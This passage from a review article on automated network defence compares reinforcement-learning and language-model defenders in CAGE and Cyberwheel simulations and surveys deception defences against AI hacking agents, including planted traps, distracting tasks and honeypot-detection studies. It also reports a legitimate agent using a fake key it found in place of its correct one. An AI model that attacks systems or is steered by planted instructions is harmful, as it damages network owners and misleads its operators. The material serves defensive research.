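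CAGE 2 provides a rough version of that comparison. The figures below add the average scores against B-line and Meander in 100-step episodes, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges that Kiely and colleagues published:

| Type of defender | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Four best entries with a selector | −30.2 to −30.5 |
| Best ensemble | −30.8 |
| Best single policy | −38.2 |
| Two other entries with a selector | −45 and −75 |

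The best selectors beat the best single policy by about eight points, but the ensemble almost matched them. An ensemble gives the same observation to several trained policies and takes the most popular action, so no part of it has to identify the attacker. Even so, the best ensemble concentrated on one type of decoy against B-line, but used a wide range of decoys and restored more machines against Meander. A defender can evidently react to an attacker's behaviour without explicitly identifying the attacker. Explicit identification also doesn't guarantee success, since the last two selectors did poorly. The entries also differed in training and other ways, so the table can't isolate the value of identification.

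*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines why two of the leading CAGE 2 entries worked. Cardiff University's agent, which came first, mostly analysed machines and tried to remove intruders, while Mindrake, which came third, mostly set up decoys. The attackers behaved much the same against both. Both defenders usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps of a break-in, and decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have immediately given the attacker full control.

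Neither defender was especially precise. Roughly half of the Cardiff agent's actions were removals, but almost none were on machines where removal could work. In about two-thirds of the agents' restores, removal would have been enough and would have avoided the 1-point penalty. The defenders got away with these mistakes because the attackers were worse. When an exploit failed, the attackers' scripts did not adjust and tended to try it again on the same service. About 40% of their service scans covered machines they had already scanned.

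According to Kiely and colleagues, a decoy takes one step to set up, but an attacker usually needs at least two to find out that it is fake. A scripted attacker that keeps returning to the decoy wastes many more steps. A learning attacker would presumably stop after the first failure, and it could imitate Meander for a few steps before heading for the server. The controller in the first challenge might recover from this trick because it could change its choice at every step, but it had trained only against attackers that followed one script from start to finish. In CAGE 4, attackers have an action for detecting decoys, which removes part of the advantage that decoys give the defender.

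### Drawing out an intruder's goal

A defender can also act to learn what the attacker wants. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2021), in *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs*, built such a defender for a honeypot, a decoy machine that holds nothing of value. The intruder could have one of three goals: to steal private data, to alter data that a business depends on, or to gain a permanent foothold with full privileges.

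They modelled the problem as an interactive POMDP, a partially observable MDP whose hidden state also includes a model of the other agent's beliefs, abilities and goals. The models are nested. A level-0 attacker plans as if nobody were defending the machine, a level-1 defender reasons about level-0 attackers, and a level-2 defender reasons about attackers who may suspect a defender. These levels describe how far each side reasons about the other, and are separate from the division between an attacker's planner and executor.

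The machine had 4,608 possible states. The defender started with 100 possible models of the attacker and could place decoy files, add a known weakness or mislead the attacker about its privileges. It received noisy observations of the attacker's actions, except when the attacker touched a decoy. In one run, the defender first took the attacker for the type that alters data and placed matching decoys. When the attacker's later actions did not fit, the defender replaced those decoys with decoys of private data before the attacker noticed anything odd.

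Shinde and colleagues compared this adaptive defender with two passive honeypots over 30 simulated trials. The adaptive defender kept the intruder busy for 5.8 steps on average, compared with 4.4 for a honeypot without decoys and 2.9 for one with every decoy in place from the start. Intruders often left the second honeypot early because they found the wrong kind of data. The adaptive defender also identified the intruder's type more accurately, often with near certainty by the sixth step. On a real machine with a scripted attacker, its estimates approached certainty but did not reach it, because the logs were harder to interpret.

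The decoys mattered because the intruders' early actions looked alike. In an appendix, an earlier version of the paper, *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020), explains that the logs alone were hardly enough to distinguish a search for private data from a search for business data, and that a search for weaknesses could look like either. Sometimes only the last step, stealing or changing the data, revealed the intruder's intent. A defender can wait for that step in a honeypot, but not on a system that holds real data.

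Each simulated attacker followed a fixed policy that was optimal for an intruder unaware of being watched. When the researchers gave the attacker even a 10% initial belief that there were decoys, it often left quickly. This prevents the honeypot from learning the intruder's goal, but the owner of a working server might welcome it. The experiment measured how long intruders stayed and how well the defender recognised them, not how much damage the defender prevented. To show that knowing the goal leads to a better response, researchers would have to test the defender on a network that intruders can damage and compare it with a defender that simply tries to drive them away.

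A defender may also be able to exploit biases in an attacker's reasoning. In *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, Shinde and Doshi (2024) built a simulated defender that exploits such biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Distorting the attacker's beliefs prolongs the attack and gives the defender more time to identify the attacker's goal. This approach depends on the attacker having the biases that the defender models. An AI attacker may have different ones, and its operator can change them by switching to another language model.

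## Do layered defenders outperform single-level ones?

Some layered defenders have clearly beaten single-level ones in simulated networks, but the layers explain only part of the advantage. The best-documented example, H-MARL, did much better with a simple written rule at the top than with a learned planner. In a separate study, a language model stopped nearly all disruption when it controlled both levels of a defender but stopped much less when it only set the goals. Neither defender worked by copying the way its attacker made decisions.

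### How H-MARL divides the work

Singh and colleagues released H-MARL, the CAGE 4 defender, in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Layered attackers have since learned to get past it. Each of the five blue agents has its own master policy and sub-policies. In the main version, the master policy chooses between investigating (looking for signs of an intruder) and recovering (removing malware or restoring a machine).

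At each step, an agent that is free to act does the following:

1. It updates its record of alerts and signs of compromise, and keeps each entry until a recovery has dealt with it.
2. The master policy chooses a job. In the version called H-MARL Expert, this is a fixed rule: recover if there are signs of compromise, such as malicious files, and otherwise investigate.
3. The sub-policy for that job sees only the information it needs and picks the action and the machine.

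Dividing decisions between a master and its sub-policies means each choice involves far fewer options than the 242 actions a single-level agent can face. The master has two options. The agent with the most to defend covers three zones, which can hold up to 48 machines. If its recovery sub-policy can either clean or restore each machine, it has up to 96 options, which it can narrow to a few using the recorded evidence.

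The master decides from evidence about the defender's own machines, so H-MARL is a clear case of layered control without plan recognition.

### A written rule beats a learned master

Singh and colleagues compared three layered designs with two single-level ones. H-MARL Expert trains only the sub-policies and keeps the fixed rule. H-MARL Meta freezes those trained sub-policies and trains a new master to choose between them. H-MARL Collective trains both levels together from scratch. In the first single-level design, each agent learns from its own observations. In the second, training also uses a critic, a neural network that estimates how good a situation is and has access to the whole simulated network.

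The attackers were all versions of the standard CAGE 4 script. One always scanned quietly, one always scanned quickly, and one concentrated on disrupting the critical service. The scores are averages over 100 episodes, and scores closer to zero are better:

| Defender | Standard attacker | Quiet | Fast | Disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level | −179.8 | −165.8 | −227.9 | −247.2 |
| Single-level, shared critic | −245.7 | −217.5 | −256.0 | −333.0 |
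| Layered, fixed rule | −129.5 | −99.5 | −118.2 | −173.2 |
| Layered, learned master | −181.6 | −184.8 | −207.7 | −278.8 |
| Layered, both levels trained together | −237.6 | −204.2 | −282.5 | −350.2 |

With the fixed rule, the layered defender lost 28% to 48% less than the better single-level one. The real improvement is probably larger, because both defenders' losses include the roughly 60 points the attacker scores on average in the undefended contractor network. Without those points, the losses against the standard attacker would be about 70 for the layered defender and 120 for the single-level one.

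The learned master removed this advantage. It roughly tied with the better single-level defender against the standard attacker, did better against the fast one and did worse against the other two. The same sub-policies had produced the best scores in the table under the fixed rule, so the weak point was the master's choice between jobs. Singh and colleagues report that the learned master trained three to five times faster than a single-level policy, but it started with sub-policies that had already trained under the fixed rule.

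Training both levels together worked even worse. The master learns which job to assign only from the results, so early in training an unskilled sub-policy can make the right job look wrong. The sub-policies also learn only from the situations in which the master calls them.

The rule also has limits. Singh and colleagues added a third job, controlling traffic between zones, which can keep an intruder out but also stops legitimate users from working. They had no good rule for when to do this, so when there were no signs of compromise, their master investigated 75% of the time and controlled traffic 25% of the time. Training with this rule became unstable, while a learned master settled quickly. When they removed the penalty for blocking users, the rule worked well again. A written master is therefore best when an expert can specify the right choice in advance, and a learned one is more useful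 when that choice depends on a trade-off that is hard to write down.

### Is it the layers or the rule?

H-MARL Expert differs from the single-level agents because it has layers and is given a rule for when to recover. Researchers could separate the effects of these two differences by giving a single-level agent the same rule as a filter, which would hide the recovery actions until there was evidence and hide all other actions afterwards. Singh and colleagues did not run that test.

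Rice and colleagues describe a close substitute in their audit of CAGE 4 results. HC-MARL, another layered defender, uses signs of compromise to filter its available actions. When its developers removed the filter, its score fell by 242 points, which erased its lead. Adding a third level didn't improve the score, which was −131.6 with two levels and −146.2 with three. Each of those scores comes from only ten test runs, and HC-MARL uses seven agents where the standard contest has five, so they are hard to compare with H-MARL's. Still, the results suggest that knowing when to recover can matter more than having another level of decisions.

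Better information helps single-level agents too. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a memory of past alerts improved a single-level agent's reward by 12%, information about malicious files improved it by a further 42%, and alerts from decoys by another 11%. If each figure is a cut in the remaining losses, the three together cut losses by more than half. That would be a bigger improvement than the fixed-rule hierarchy then made against the standard attacker. All the defenders in the table had this information, so it does not explain the differences between them.

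H-MARL Expert was also much more selective, with about 73% of its recoveries on infected machines, compared with 61% for the learned master and 27% for the better single-level defender. The score doesn't fully reflect the benefit of layering, because the learned master and the single-level defender scored nearly the same, but the critical service was disrupted less often under the learned master (1.14 times per episode, compared with 1.54).

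This selectiveness matters because the simulator takes a point for every restore. Rice and colleagues measured its effect by comparing H-MARL Expert with KEEP, a strong single-level defender, on the same 100 episodes. KEEP represents the network as a graph and treats actions as operations on its nodes and links, so it can handle networks of different sizes (King, Bowman and Huang, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2025). H-MARL Expert scored 51 points better. It ordered about 37 restores per episode, compared with about 77 for KEEP, which accounts for 40 of the 51 points.

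H-MARL's lead grew to 273 points against the more disruptive attacker that Rice and colleagues designed, and the difference in restores accounts for only about 33 of those points. But both defenders lost about six times as much as they had against the standard script, with H-MARL falling from −136 to −843. Its layers did not make it robust to an attacker that behaved differently from those it had trained against.

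One trained policy of each kind may also be too little evidence for a comparison. After fixing faults in KEEP's training program, Rice and colleagues retrained it with three random seeds and got scores from −317 to −190. That spread is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. If other defenders vary as much, a researcher could make either design look better by retraining it. The two best scores in the contest itself, −113.8 and −118.5, were better than H-MARL's, but those teams have not released their code, so other researchers can't test what made their defenders work.

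### What one level can do with a better view

In CAGE 2, a single-level defender has beaten the best layered one. Cardiff University had won the CAGE 2 contest with a selector that chose between trained specialists. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, trained one policy that did better than Cardiff's and needed fewer training episodes.

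Their defender improves its view of the network before it chooses an action. It maintains a belief b(s), the probability that the network is in state s. After taking action d and receiving observation o, it updates the belief to

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, d) × Σ P(s′ | s, d) b(s),

where the sum runs over every state s the network might have been in. The sum predicts where the network has gone, and the first factor favours states that would explain the new observation. CAGE 2 has about 10³⁹ possible states, far too many to track exactly. Le and Stadler therefore use a particle filter, which follows a manageable sample of possible states and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence.

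This defence has one level of control and a detailed model of the attack. The attacker's fixed script is part of the formula P(s′ | s, d), because the next state depends on what the attacker does. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a good defender needs layers, but it provides little evidence about whether a defender needs to understand the attacker. If an attacker did not follow the assumed script, the filter's predictions could be wrong, and the policy would then act on a wrong estimate of the network's state.

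### A language model as planner, then as executor

Doppalapudi and colleagues (October 2026) tested which level of a defender matters more. In their Cyberwheel defender, the planner chooses a subnet and the executor acts within it. They first trained both levels with reinforcement learning, then replaced the planner with a language model and kept the trained executor, and finally used the language model at both levels. The language models had no training on the task, while the researchers trained the learned defender separately for each network size.

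Their main measure is the share of steps on which the attacker successfully disrupted a server. The results for Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, were as follows:

| Network | Both levels trained | Language model as planner only | Language model at both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 machines | 1.22% | 16.45% | 0.10% |
| 100 machines | 5.10% | 3.20% | 0.05% |
| 1,010 machines | 15.20% | 9.25% | 0.00% |

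On the largest network, the attacker disrupted a server about 15 times per 100-step episode against the trained defender and about nine times against the language-model planner. The attacker never succeeded when the language model controlled both levels.

On the smallest network, the same change of planner made the defence far worse. The trained executor had learned alongside a trained planner, and the language model may have sent it to subnets at times it had not learned to handle. A planner and an executor that each work well can still work badly together. The choice of planner mattered a great deal on this network, since Foundation-Sec-8B allowed disruption on only 0.25% of steps in the same role.

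On the largest network, the choice of planner hardly mattered:

| Model | Disruption as planner only | Disruption at both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.10% | 14.10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.25% | 2.95% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 8.40% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.25% | 0.10% |
| Trendyol-70B, a security model | 10.85% | 11.60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.25% | 0.00% |

With the trained executor, a 3-billion-parameter planner did as well as a 70-billion-parameter one. When the same models also chose the actions, the small one allowed disruption on 14% of steps and the large one on none. Carrying out the defence well therefore seems to have mattered more than choosing well where to defend. Size alone did not provide that skill, since Trendyol-70B did badly and the much smaller Foundation-Sec did well.

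Three of the planners produced identical results on this network, including the rates of successful movement between machines (11.75%) and of failed or diverted attacks (25.00%). All the tests used the same random seed, and the trained executor always took its highest-rated action, so this would happen if the three planners chose the same subnets throughout. The executor was probably responding to its goals, because the other three planners produced different results.

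The network may have made the planner's job easy. Shaikh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, describe a Cyberwheel network of 1,010 machines that has no links between subnets, so an attacker cannot leave the one where it starts. If Doppalapudi and colleagues used the same network, the planner only had to find the subnet with the intruder and stay there, and a more capable planner could hardly do better. The defender would also have faced an attack in only one subnet, however many machines the network contained.

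The near-zero disruption rates don't account for any legitimate work that the defence itself interrupted. A defender could stop most attacks by isolating every machine in the threatened subnet, including those in use. The simulator penalises unnecessary isolation, but Doppalapudi and colleagues published neither the total rewards nor the number of healthy machines each defender isolated. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the large models isolated machines selectively or just cut off more of the network.

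The tests were also small, with each defender playing 20 episodes with one random seed against a scripted attacker. The experiment didn't include a single-level language model, so it can't show that the model needed two levels. It also didn't include a defender with a trained planner and a language-model executor, which would show how much of the improvement came from execution alone. Doppalapudi and colleagues name this combination as a next step.

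### Language models without a hierarchy

Language models without a hierarchy did badly in an earlier CAGE 4 test. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with five trained agents based on KEEP. Across several scripted attackers, the language-model team's average score was −2,547 and the trained team's was −493. Against the attacker that focused on disruption, the language models scored worse than a team that did nothing. They also took 78 minutes for a run that the trained agents finished in 45 seconds.

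Several features of the test besides the lack of a hierarchy held the language models back, so the results don't show that they need one to defend a network. At each step, the model saw only a report on the current situation and its last action. Castro and colleagues deliberately left the scoring rules out of the prompt to keep it realistic. They also warned the model that restoring a machine would interrupt its users, which may be why it avoided restores. Each result came from only two episodes.

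The model also had no option to wait, although many CAGE 4 actions take several steps. The simulator silently drops any order that an agent gives while its previous action is still running. Rice and colleagues point to an episode in which about a fifth of a language model's decisions fell under the theme of ordering an analysis while a decoy was still being set up. KEEP and H-MARL both check whether they are busy before they act.

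The Cyberwheel task was much easier to describe in words. The executor had three kinds of action and a single subnet to deal with, while a CAGE 4 agent has between 92 and 242 possible actions. A hierarchy probably helps a language model here the same way it helps a trained agent, by reducing the number of options to consider. However, the studies used different models, simulators and scoring, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference was due to the hierarchy.

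### Dogfights and Go

Results from other contests also give little reason to think that a more elaborate defender is always stronger. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, AI pilots fought each other in simulated F-16s. Lockheed Martin's agent was hierarchical, with an upper level that chose among specialised flying policies. It reached the final and lost to an agent from a small company, Heron Systems. The two teams trained their agents differently, so one final can't show that the hierarchy caused the loss, and finishing second of eight suggests that it was no great handicap. The result does show that a layered agent can lose a fast contest in which the quality of each manoeuvre matters.

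Go is a better test of foresight because the strongest Go programs search many moves ahead before they play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against one of these programs, KataGo, while KataGo was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. The attacker was not good at Go in general, but it had learned to steer KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. Searching further ahead did not reliably correct the mistake.

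In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to repair the weakness: training programs on examples of the attack, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

These Go results are evidence that a defender can look at least as far ahead as its attacker and still lose if the attacker has practised against it. The same risk applies to any network defender that stays fixed while attackers train, whether it has one level or two. The results are not evidence against layered control, because Go programs don't have a separate planner and executor.

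### Does it help to mirror the attacker?

The attackers in the CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel comparisons were scripts with no learned planner, so the defenders' improvements can't have come from mirroring the attacker's hierarchy. H-MARL's advantage fits the simpler explanation that a good rule decides when to recover and each sub-policy then has a smaller problem to learn. In Cyberwheel, the largest improvement came when a capable language model took over the actions as well as the goals, which suggests that better execution produced the gain.

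*DeepStage* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) presents the defender that comes closest to mirroring the attacker's plan. It turns system logs and network alerts into a provenance graph, estimates the probability that the attacker is at each of six stages, and passes these estimates to a layered policy. Phan and colleagues describe the policy's upper level in two ways. In one, it selects the current stage, and a sub-policy for that stage chooses the response. In the other, it chooses among four kinds of defence: monitoring, access control, containment and repair. The first design would follow the attacker's plan, while the second would organise the defender's own tools, as H-MARL does.

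DeepStage was tested on six virtual machines against scripted attacks generated from ten basic plans. It kept the attacker from reaching critical stages, such as remote control or data theft, in 84.7% of episodes. The rate was 76.7% for a version whose rewards did not depend on the attack stage and 68.5% for an older single-level defender based on attack graphs.

The difference of eight points is less informative about mirroring than it looks. In training, the reward at stage k was

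R = α_k × (security gain) − β_k × λ × (cost of the action),

and the comparison version set both α_k and β_k to 1. As far as the description shows, it kept the hierarchy and the stage estimates. The experiment therefore tested a change in the reward, and did not test whether inferring the stage or having two levels was useful. Phan and colleagues say that the weights should make the defender more willing to take disruptive action late in an attack. But in the values they list, α_k and β_k rise almost together, from 0.5 each at reconnaissance to 2 each at data theft. Later stages count for more overall, but disruptive actions become no cheaper relative to their benefit. The older defender differs in its inputs, actions and training as well as its structure, so the larger gap of 16 points can't settle the question either.

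Single-level defenders may hardly respond to the attacker's progress unless designed to. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, trained several kinds for CAGE 4 and found no consistent relationship between the defenders' actions and the attacker's. The defenders tended to respond more forcefully once the attacker had gained access to a machine, but they often kept analysing machines that the attacker already fully controlled. Such a defender could improve a good deal just by reacting to clear evidence of infection, as H-MARL's written rule does.

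To find out whether mirroring helps, researchers would need to compare three defenders with the same information and actions: one with a single level, one with a planner organised around its own jobs, and one with a planner organised around the attacker's estimated goal or stage. Each would face attackers with and without a planner. If mirroring matters, the third defender's advantage should be largest against attackers with a planner.

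## What can a defender do without knowing the attacker's plan?

A defender can stop many attacks without inferring the attacker's goal. It can block a step that the attacks all require, fix the weaknesses that offer the easiest routes, or send a suspected attacker to a harmless copy of the system. In tests published in November 2026, such a copy protected the real web application in every valid run against ARTEX, an attack tool already used in real intrusions. The defence worked without identifying which of eight possible goals ARTEX was pursuing. The main difficulties are weaknesses the defender doesn't know about, attackers who are already inside, and harm to legitimate users.

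### Steps that every plan shares

The best places to block an attack and the best places to learn about it can be different. The gateway in the running example is a shared step, so cutting it stops either attack, at a cost of 3. But seeing an attacker cross it is useless for plan recognition, because both kinds of attacker are certain to do so and the odds stay even. The probe of the reporting tool reveals a good deal about the attacker's goal, but blocking it would only push the attacker onto a slightly longer route.

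A defender who doesn't know the attacker's plan needs to find a point that every route passes through. Every intrusion has an entry stage, but intruders can enter in different ways. One may use a stolen password and another an unpatched web server. In the simulated Equifax network, all routes to the databases required login details stored on a web server. Removing those details would have protected the databases from every attacker in that simulation, whatever its plan.

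### Finding the cheapest fixes

When no single point lies on every attack route, the defender needs a set of fixes that together block them all. If each fix removes one connection in the attack graph, finding the cheapest set that separates the attacker from its targets is the minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly. To protect several targets at once, the defender adds an imaginary end point that every target leads to, then finds the cheapest way to cut the attacker off from that end point.

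Real fixes are less tidy. One patch may remove the same flaw from fifty machines, and some exploits need several conditions at once. A complete cut may also cost too much, in which case the defender wants to know how much protection a smaller budget would buy. Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Planning*, developed a method for this. The name comes from games in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Their program works as follows:

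1. It applies a possible set of fixes to a model of the network.
2. A planning program finds the attacker's cheapest plan against the repaired network.
3. The program discards the set if another costs no more and makes the attack at least as hard, with an improvement in at least one of the two.

The remaining sets show the best protection available at each price. In the network tests, the cost of an exploit is −ln p, where p is its chance of success. Probabilities multiply along a route, so these costs add, and an ordinary planner can find the attack most likely to succeed by finding the one with the lowest total cost. For example, exploits with chances of 0.8 and 0.5 cost 0.223 and 0.693, for a total of 0.916, which is −ln 0.4. If the fixes leave the attacker no route, the attacker's cost is infinite and the fixes form a cut.

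Suppose an attacker who crosses the gateway in the running example can continue through a flaw in a web server, which works 80% of the time, or one in a mail server, which works 50% of the time. Either flaw leads to both targets, and fixing each costs 1:

| Defender spends | Fixes | Chance that the best single route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.8 |
| 1 | Web server | 0.5 |
| 2 | Both servers | 0 |

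Fixing only the mail server would be a waste, because the attacker would use the web server anyway. Cutting the gateway for 3 also reduces the chance to zero, but the two fixes do this for less and don't shut out legitimate users.

In *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis*, Speicher and colleagues (2019) showed how to build such a model largely automatically from a network scan and a public database of known flaws. They generated artificial networks with about five flaws and five possible fixes per machine. Their program finished more than half of its analyses within 30 minutes on networks of up to 800 machines. When the defender's budget was two and a half times the smallest useful one, the best fixes reduced the attacker's chance of success to zero in almost half of the solved cases, while in the rest some known route stayed open.

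The method considers only one exchange, in which the defender makes fixes and then the attacker attacks. To save computation, it looks for the attacker's best single route and counts the attack as failed if any step on that route fails. This can understate the danger. With no fixes in the example, an attacker who tried the mail server after failing at the web server would succeed 90% of the time, not the 80% the method calculates.

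### Unknown flaws and attackers already inside

A cut may fail if the graph omits an attack path. Suppose the company also has a third flaw that nobody has found, and that an attack through it has a 50% chance of success. After spending 2 on the known flaws, the defender believes that it is safe, but the attacker still has that chance. Cutting the gateway would have stopped this attack too, so the more expensive measure can be the better choice when a defender doubts that its list of flaws is complete. That doubt is reasonable, since even the designers of the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network did not foresee every route that AI models found through it.

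The model can include an unknown flaw as an exploit that is expensive for the attacker to buy or develop. AI may be making such exploits less expensive. In May 2026, Google reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The exploit still required a valid username and password, so an organisation that kept those safe would have stopped the attack without knowing about the flaw. This is a good reason to require several independent conditions for access to anything important.

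A gateway offers no protection against a dishonest employee or an intruder who already controls an employee's laptop. The defender can model this case by marking the laptop as the attacker's starting point and running the analysis again. The cheapest fixes may then be quite different, and the new routes may not share a point that the defender can afford to protect. In the running example, the defender's remaining options would be to protect the database, the server or both.

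### Making an attacker reveal its goal sooner

A defender can also change its network so that attackers reveal their goal earlier. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure for this called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route to one goal while still being on a shortest route to another. A low number means the goal becomes clear early.

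Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates. Suppose nobody can move diagonally and both gates are four steps ahead, but one is two steps to the left and the other is two steps to the right. A traveller can walk straight ahead for four steps without revealing a destination. The fifth step has to be to one side, which reveals the gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

A barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces this to 0, because the attacker's first step must then be left or right, which reveals which gate they are heading for. The barrier removes ten of the 15 shortest routes to each gate but leaves the five that begin with a sideways step, so each gate is still six steps away.

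To calculate the measure on larger maps, Keren and colleagues plan for two imaginary agents with different goals and give them a small discount for every step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so the agents stay on shortest routes and part as late as they can. The measure is the number of steps they take before parting. On four sets of standard planning problems, none of which involved a computer network, their better search method found a helpful change in between 9% and 47% of cases without lengthening the shortest route to any goal.

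The method assumes that the defender sees every step and that the agent takes a shortest route. A deceptive attacker can break the second assumption with a small detour. In the airport, a traveller who accepts two extra steps can step left, walk ahead four steps and step right again. After those six steps, the traveller is equally close to both gates, so the barrier hasn't helped the defender tell which one is the goal. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends the measure to agents that take longer routes, deliberately or not. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers steps the defender can't see and shows how to choose where to add sensors instead of barriers.

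This approach can conflict with the search for shared steps. A single gateway gives the defender one place to block, but an attacker can reach it without revealing which target they are after. If the company gave the database and the server separate entrances, an attacker would have to choose between them at the start, but the defender would have two entrances to protect. The better design depends on whether the defender can tolerate blocking the shared step during an attack.

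### Traps for language models

Decoys and false information can disrupt an attacker's planning. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) designed 15 techniques against hacking agents that run on language models. Some hide valuable systems behind misleading information, some offer tempting fakes that reveal whoever uses them, and others give the attacker many useless leads to follow.

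The useless leads directly affect the planner's choice of tasks. In a test of the attack tool PentestGPT, researchers put one obviously valuable task in its written plan and gradually added irrelevant ones. After about 60 additions, the tool chose the valuable task only about 20% of the time, down from 100%, even though the whole plan still fitted in the model's context. False information can also work against an attacker without a separate planner, because a single model in a loop still has to act on what it reads.

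When attacking agents read a trap, it worked 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the language model. In a fuller test, PentestGPT ran on GPT-4o against 11 practice machines, with three attempts at each. It broke into seven of the machines when they had no traps, and into none when each contained ten. The four machines it never broke into provide little evidence about the defence. All the models dated from 2024.

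The researchers also let the attacker prepare for the traps:

| Attacker's preparation | Traps that still worked | Harmless information wrongly avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | Not applicable |
| Relevant passages from the paper | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Instructions describing the traps | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Several trap detectors voting | 14.2% | 25.1% |

An attacker with instructions avoided nearly every trap but became too suspicious to do its job. The voting detectors offered a better balance. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that such an attacker would still have a 78% chance of falling for at least one of ten traps. That assumes the traps are independent, but an attacker that recognises one trap may well recognise others like it.

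Attackers do much better against ready-made decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) told an AI attacker how to interpret the known signs that give away three open-source honeypots. Its rate of correct identification rose from 19% to 97%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on the real service. Without the explanation, the attacker had collected almost the same evidence but rarely drew the right conclusion. The researchers also disabled one of the honeypots without its monitoring detecting this, so a decoy that attackers recognise can itself become a weakness.

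The two studies are compatible because widely used honeypots have fixed signs that an attacker can learn, while newly written false information looks much like ordinary information. Planted instructions, such as a hidden order to stop the attack, may stop working sooner than either. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that phrasing a trap as an instruction usually made it less effective, and *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

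*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, examines 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models and concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. Because the company sells security products, tests of complete attacks by other researchers are more persuasive.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defense against complete attacks by newer models. Before an attack, a language model reads a web application's code, predicts its weak points and plans fake pages and credentials. Ordinary software then watches each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or sends a suspicious request to a predicted weak point, the software redirects all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

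The attackers had to find and exploit a flaw without a description of it, and any of eight results counted as success, including reading a secret file and logging in as an administrator. They attacked each application once without the defence and once with the basic version of it:

| Attacker | Applications | Real one compromised, no defence | Real one compromised, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
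| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy, so the attacker achieved one of its goals, but not against the real application. The defender did not have to guess what the attacker wanted, because the copy contained everything in the real application except its secrets. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in a quarter of all defended tasks, which would have misled whoever was running it.

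These zeros are less certain than they look. Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the first set were valid. For the 30 tasks that ARTEX had solved without the defence and that had a valid defended run, the results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11.6% for the defence. ARTEX also ran on a small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Opus 4.8 got through five times, even though Roh and colleagues had designed the defence around its behaviour. Models stronger than either were available by December 2026.

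The main remaining risk is an exploit that reaches the real application before the software has identified the attacker. An attacker that changed its identity would also be treated as a new visitor, much as a chatbot user can escape monitoring by opening another account. If the software mistook a customer for an attacker, the customer would presumably place orders on a copy of the application, and nobody would read those orders.

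Decoys are less reliable when attackers can ignore them. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, which places fakes next to the real weakness and leaves the weakness open. It reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. But attackers facing AgentSnare, another such system, never exploited the real weakness in up to three attempts on each of 15 tasks.

### Would a simple repair do as well?

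If the defender knows about a weakness, repairing it may make a decoy unnecessary. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this on a small web service that leaked a real access key. An AI attacker copied the protected records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the 20 after Ghifiardi closed it. In a third version, he replaced the leaked key with a fake one that would expose anyone who used it. The attacker again got no records, so the decoy prevented no more theft than the repair. But the decoy also identified the attacker and blocked its access in 19 of the 20 sessions, which the repair alone could not do.

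In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi had left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere. The attacker went straight to the leak and never touched the decoys. That trial had only one session for each type of decoy, and all the tests used small models, but it is plausible that an attacker with a working route has no reason to explore. A decoy is therefore more useful on the route the attacker is likely to take.

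Decoys also depend on legitimate users never touching them. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key but used the fake one it had found instead, and the defence blocked the agent. As companies give more routine work to AI agents, such mistakes could become common. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are narrow and easy to undo, such as blocking one user for 15 minutes.

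### Is there time to infer anything?

Waiting to learn the attacker's goal makes sense only if

time to detect + time to infer + time to respond < time left before the damage,

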